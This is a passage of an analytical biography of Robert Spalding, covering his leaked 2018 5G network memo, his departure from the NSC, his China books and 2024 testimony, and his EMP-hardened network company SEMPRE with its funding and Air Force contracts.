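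The leaked draft does not support this. Under its preferred option, the United States would build and run the network, and the section on local rules describes the same option with the phrases "USG Owned" and "USG secures" (USG is the US government). Even in *Stealth War*, Spalding says he compared "a government build-out of 5G" to Eisenhower's highways.

He has a case on some points. He did not propose taking over the carriers' existing networks, and the carriers could have built new ones at higher frequencies. The memo says that financing "relies on private capital", but it doesn't explain how that fits with government construction. The newer draft that Axios' source described may have been closer to the plan in his book. "Nationalization" is a fair word for the option he recommended in the leaked version, if it means building a new public network rather than seizing private ones.

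### Leaving the White House

Spalding's last day at the NSC was January 31, three days after the leak. The Washington Post first reported his departure that Friday, citing unnamed officials. The blog Media Confidential (2018) carried a detailed version of the Post's story. Spalding declined to comment but later gave his side in *Stealth War*.

| | Unnamed officials, in the Post | Spalding, in *Stealth War* |
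|---|---|---|
| When he learned he was leaving | Before the leak | The same week as the leak |
| What happened | His detail ended and the NSC did not renew it; he was not fired or disciplined | He was "in effect, fired" |
| Why | He had pushed the plan beyond his role and ahead of the administration | A large telecom company had pressed the administration to remove him |
| Who leaked the plan | No evidence against him, though some officials held him responsible because he had shared it so widely | He has "no idea" |

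The official service record confirms only that he left the position in January 2018. Axios, The Hill's *Security Council official behind 5G network plan no longer at White House* and Military.com's *Air Force General Leaves NSC After Leak of 5G Telecom Memo* repeat the Post's story, so they do not corroborate it.

The disagreement over whether he was fired is mostly about wording, since the officials themselves said that his advocacy had contributed to the decision to send him back. The timing matters more, because if he knew before January 28 that he was leaving, the public uproar cannot have caused his removal. A telecom company could still have complained earlier, since Nokia's comment shows that the draft had already reached the industry. But Spalding does not name the company or the people who told him about the pressure.

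The officials' explanation is more convincing, partly because Spalding later said something similar. "Nobody told me to do it," he told Axios in 2021. "I did it on my own." That fits the complaint that he had gone beyond his role, though it fits less well with the Post's report that part of his job had been to canvass companies and outside groups about the plan. Most likely the idea was his, his superiors let him consult on it, and he began to promote it before they had decided anything. He returned to the Air Force as special assistant to its vice chief of staff and began the process of retiring.

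## Author, commentator and company founder since 2018

In February 2018 Spalding became special assistant to the Air Force's vice chief of staff. This is the last assignment in his official service record, which is current as of September 2018. On January 4, 2019, Bloomberg's *‘Mayhem and Mass Surveillance’ Ahead if China Dominates 5G Networks* described him as retired, so he probably left the service in the last months of 2018.

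He soon joined the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, as a senior fellow. Its undated announcement calls Nikki Haley the former ambassador to the United Nations, a post she left at the end of 2018, so it probably dates from 2019 or later. The institute's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) also lists him, along with H. R. McMaster, his former superior at the NSC. At Hudson he worked on US-China relations and American leadership in technology and the economy. He spoke at a Hudson event on Chinese telecoms in October 2023. His main writing since retirement is two books published by Penguin.

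### The January 2019 memo

Spalding kept working on 5G, and in the first days of 2019 he sent national security professionals a new memo, which Bloomberg obtained. He warned that if China dominated 5G, it could cause mayhem and carry out mass surveillance. Because Huawei and ZTE had government subsidies, he wrote, other suppliers would eventually be unable to compete, leaving buyers no alternative. Once China also controlled the market for connected devices, it could "weaponize cities" by making self-driving cars run over pedestrians or sending drones into airliners' engines.

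The argument is weakest when it moves from networks to devices. Cars and drones come from many manufacturers, and whoever runs a network does not automatically control the machines connected to it. Spalding partly addressed this by proposing a network, to be built within three years, that would monitor connected devices and isolate infected ones. It would use encryption and a secure supply chain. He also proposed that the United States push Huawei and ZTE out of other democracies.

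The memo set out no role for the government, and Spalding wrote that a company with access to enough airwaves could build the network. The government would still have had a large part, because it decides who gets the airwaves. Spalding told Bloomberg that the proposal had hardly changed since the previous year, but he had dropped the most controversial feature of the leaked draft, its preference for a government-built network.

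### "Stealth War" and "War Without Rules"

*Stealth War: How China Took Over While America's Elite Slept*, published in October 2019, argues that the Chinese Communist Party has been at war with the United States for years without firing a shot. Spalding describes a campaign that runs through trade, investment, technology, universities, infrastructure and diplomacy. He puts much of the blame on Americans, saying that business leaders and politicians did not resist because many of them were benefiting from China.

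Spalding's *War Without Rules: China's Playbook for Global Domination* (2022) is a reader's guide to *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two PLA colonels that he had once dismissed. The weapons they discuss include hacking, financial attacks, trade, law and the media. Spalding compares their ideas with what China has done since and concludes that their book describes the party's actual strategy.

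### Testimony to the House Oversight Committee

On April 17, 2024, Spalding testified at a hearing on Chinese political warfare, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Defending America from the Chinese Communist Party’s Political Warfare, Part I* (2024). The other witnesses were Grant Newsham, a retired Marine colonel; Peter Mattis, president of the Jamestown Foundation, where Spalding was a board member; and Timothy Snyder, a Yale historian whom the Democrats had invited.

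In his written statement, Spalding (2024) recalled leaving Shanghai in 2004 with such admiration for the Chinese people that he hoped to work in China after he retired. He later decided that he had not understood the Communist Party. He mainly argued that influence is "far easier, less risky" and more effective than weapons in a connected world. In his account, Chinese companies attract American businesses and banks with promises of profit, and those businesses then press Washington to maintain economic ties. He said that universities come to depend on Chinese grants and tuition, and local politicians on promises of jobs. He also said that the shopping app Temu harvests personal data, while TikTok spreads distrust of the American political system.

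Spalding proposed to "completely separate" the institutions of the free world from the party's influence, but did not say which laws or policies would achieve this. Newsham was much more specific. For example, he asked Congress to repeal China's permanent normal trade status and to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if they did not immediately meet listing standards.

One of Spalding's historical examples is also doubtful. He said that B-2 strikes on targets important to the Serbian elite in 1999 convinced them to hand over Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president. Serbia sent Milosevic to The Hague in June 2001, two years after the bombing and several months after he lost an election and fell from power. The bombing may have weakened him, but it did not lead directly to his handover.

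### How he infers China's role

Spalding had trouble giving examples at the hearing. Glenn Grothman, a Republican, asked what TikTok was telling young people that was untrue. Spalding mentioned the message that China does not seek to dominate other countries, but identified no video or account. Asked what gave young Americans a negative view of their own country, he cited Chinese diplomats who had called the United States systemically racist at a meeting in Alaska, but their remark is not evidence about TikTok.

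This is a serious problem with his reading of China more generally. He often starts from an outcome that suits the party and infers that the party caused it. In an August 2025 interview for The Epoch Times' program American Thought Leaders, titled *Cyber Loopholes, Rare Earth Metals and Cognitive Warfare*, he said that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China again because Beijing was withholding rare-earth magnets. When the host, Jan Jekielek, asked whether he knew this as a fact, Spalding replied, "Not as a fact," but said that the magnets had started to flow after the two sides met. He also said that China could influence the New York Times through its shareholders and advertisers, but he didn't name a case in which it had.

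*War Without Rules* has the same problem. China has used hacking and economic pressure, but other states did so long before *Unrestricted Warfare* was published in 1999. Even if a later event resembles a passage in the book, that does not show that anyone was following it. The two colonels drew heavily on foreign examples, including the American campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, and their book can be read as a study of how war was changing as easily as a plan for China.

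The best reply is that the party is secretive and does not need to give explicit orders. Spalding told The Epoch Times that he had learned in China to look at the party's interests rather than look for a "smoking gun". He also said that Chinese law obliges citizens to spy for the government. Mattis similarly told the House Oversight Committee that a nominally private company will respond to the party's demands if it hosts a party committee and is closely tied to national strategies. Some Chinese influence campaigns are also well documented. Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, cited 170 inauthentic Facebook pages and accounts that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies had identified as part of one such campaign.

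That reply justifies suspicion and makes the claim about magnets reasonable, since China had an obvious means of pressure and the timing fits. It supports the claim about the New York Times much less. The Facebook case also shows that investigators can find direct evidence of Chinese operations, so it is fair to ask Spalding for more such evidence.

Snyder raised a different objection at the hearing. He argued that political warfare works only through people in the target country, and that Chinese propaganda about Ukraine had borrowed Russian themes that members of Congress then repeated. Spalding partly agrees. He has called the Chinese Communist Party the third major party in American politics, one that aims to keep the other two fighting. But he told The Epoch Times that the concentration of power in American media and technology companies arose for economic reasons, without Chinese direction.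 If so, separating from China would leave much of the problem in place.

### What SEMPRE sells

Spalding's company, SEMPRE, makes mobile network equipment meant to keep working in a disaster or an attack. The name stands for "Secure EMP-Resistant Edge". An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of energy, for example from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, that can disable electronics. Edge computing means processing data near where it is produced, for example at a cell tower, instead of in a distant data center.

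He traces the idea to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. New Orleans lost power and communications while he was at Whiteman, flying a bomber designed to stay in contact through a nuclear war. He began work on the company around the time he retired and launched it publicly in 2021.

Spalding told The Epoch Times that a B-2 pilot could shut down communications and computing across the United States by hitting a few sites belonging to Amazon and the three big carriers. He was right that ordinary cell towers depend on central sites to route calls and on large data centers to run most apps, but he offered no analysis to show that hitting so few sites would be enough.

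SEMPRE puts a small 5G network, a set of servers and a satellite link in one box. If the main network fails, nearby phones can connect to the box and use essential apps running on it. The SEMPRE T model is 36 inches across and weighs about 300 pounds, according to Janes, a defense publisher. It is protected against EMP and designed to stop an enemy from removing the lid or cutting into the case. Air Force Global Strike Command reported that SEMPRE set up its equipment in less than ten minutes at a 2023 demonstration. In another test, the equipment switched automatically between satellite, fiber and optical links through the air when a connection failed.

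Spalding says his company, SEMPRE, found that an ordinary phone can make calls and stream video during an EMP, so the equipment it connects to is what needs protection. When one carrier asked SEMPRE to harden its existing towers, he refused because it would cost too much, and proposed adding a small unit designed from the start to survive. He says protecting the country this way would cost "pennies on the dollar" compared with building a full network. But he also says the system runs at reduced capacity in an emergency, so he is comparing the price of a basic service with that of a complete one.

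### Investors and contracts

SEMPRE raised $20 million in 2021, mostly from the private investment offices of wealthy people. Goff Capital, which invests for the Texas real estate investor John Goff, led the round, and Hayman Capital Management joined it, according to Edge Infrastructure Review's *Sempre secures $20M for hardened 5G towers with edge compute*. The company was then still looking for major customers for a network of hardened towers. Axios doubted there would be broad demand, since 5G was spreading quickly and carriers were also moving data centers closer to their users. SEMPRE later bought NewSpace Networks, which worked on providing cloud services over satellite and other limited connections.

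The next known investment in the company was $10 million in September 2024. Janes reported that the lead investors were 90 Degree North Holdings and AE Ventures, which has a strategic partnership with Boeing. By then Spalding was presenting the product as a way to bring mobile networks and data centers to the battlefield.

The Air Force has been an important customer. Global Strike Command, which oversees the bombers Spalding used to fly, gave SEMPRE a two-year, $1.8 million contract after the 2023 demonstration. SEMPRE and its partner, Instant Connect, finished the work ahead of schedule, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Sempre, Instant Connect Provide Secure, Resilient Communication Network to DOD*.

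A much larger contract followed in March 2026, for counter-drone equipment and a SEMPRE T network at Whiteman, Spalding's old base. HigherGov's *FA462526C0009* (2026), an entry in a database of federal contracts, records a single bid and a maximum value of $48.7 million, but the Air Force had committed only $3.4 million. HigherGov marks the contract as complete, so SEMPRE may never receive the rest. These sums are payment for work, separate from the $30 million from investors.

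VCBacked's *SEMPRE* (2026) lists newer financing, a loan or other debt in May 2026. But it puts the company's total funding at $10 million, less than the 2021 round alone, so the entry is too unreliable to establish that the deal took place.

### Selling a remedy for the danger

Spalding sells protection against dangers he warns the public about, and his public profile helps the business. Rhydon Lee of Goff Capital told Axios that he was attracted to Spalding himself as well as to the product, and that competition with China would bring more investment into fields like SEMPRE's. The headline of SEMPRE's launch announcement called Spalding the "Chief Architect" of the National Security Strategy, a title the evidence does not support.

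He came closest to answering the concern in the 2025 interview. "I don't care if it's us or somebody else," he said of SEMPRE's work, as long as someone protected society from a catastrophic loss of communications. He also described the company as an American way to solve a problem, using private money instead of a government program.

His record suggests that he is sincere. He pressed for secure networks while at the White House, before he had a product to sell, and he introduced himself to Congress in 2024 as SEMPRE's chief executive. His written testimony did not ask for spending on hardened networks. But this doesn't show that the danger is as large as he says. The case for the product is strongest for storms, fires and cyberattacks, which happen regularly. He told IoT Evolution World that the system was also built to handle these. A nuclear EMP attack on the United States has never happened,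 and its likelihood is much harder to judge.

### Statements on artificial intelligence

Spalding has said fairly little about AI. It is not the main subject of either book, and his 2024 written testimony does not mention it. His 2018 proposal treated AI mainly as something that the leader in 5G would also dominate.

SEMPRE's equipment can run AI at a military base instead of in a large data center, and in the August 2025 interview Spalding said he wanted to use this to detect and stop small drones. His example was Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers earlier that year. He did not say whether a person would have to approve each response.

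Spalding also said that social media platforms collect data about people and use it to change their attitudes, and that the platforms were now adding AI. When Jekielek suggested that SEMPRE's network could be used for "pretty high level surveillance", Spalding agreed that this was a concern. He promised to run the company according to the values of the US Constitution and criticized the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that expanded government surveillance. He did not describe any technical limit that would prevent a customer from misusing the equipment.

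Spalding is concerned with what governments and companies do with AI. He has made no known statements about loss of control, the possibility that people could become unable to direct or shut down an advanced AI system.

### We Build the Wall

Spalding was also on the board of We Build the Wall, a group that raised private donations for a wall on the Mexican border. On August 20, 2020, federal prosecutors charged four people connected to the group with defrauding donors. The four included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, but not Spalding.

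He told The Guardian that he wanted to wait and see, because people are presumed innocent until proven guilty, and that he would be "disappointed" if the allegations proved true. That was a reasonable response on the day of the charges, but it did not address what the board had known about the group's money. Trump pardoned Bannon in January 2021. Two of the other defendants pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted the third in October 2022.

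### Roles in 2026

Spalding's main job is running SEMPRE. The Epoch Times introduced him as SEMPRE's chief executive in August 2025. There is no sign that he has left, although the March 2026 contract record does not name him.

He may still hold his other positions, but the evidence for them dates from 2024. He joined the board of the Jamestown Foundation, a research organization that covers China and Russia, in August 2019, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Jamestown Welcomes New Board Member Brigadier General (ret.) Robert Spalding* (2019). SEMPRE's *Rob Spalding*, the profile supplied to Congress for the April 2024 hearing, still listed that seat and his Hudson fellowship. It also listed him as a senior associate fellow of the Henry Jackson Society in London and a board member of the Military Cyber Professional Association.
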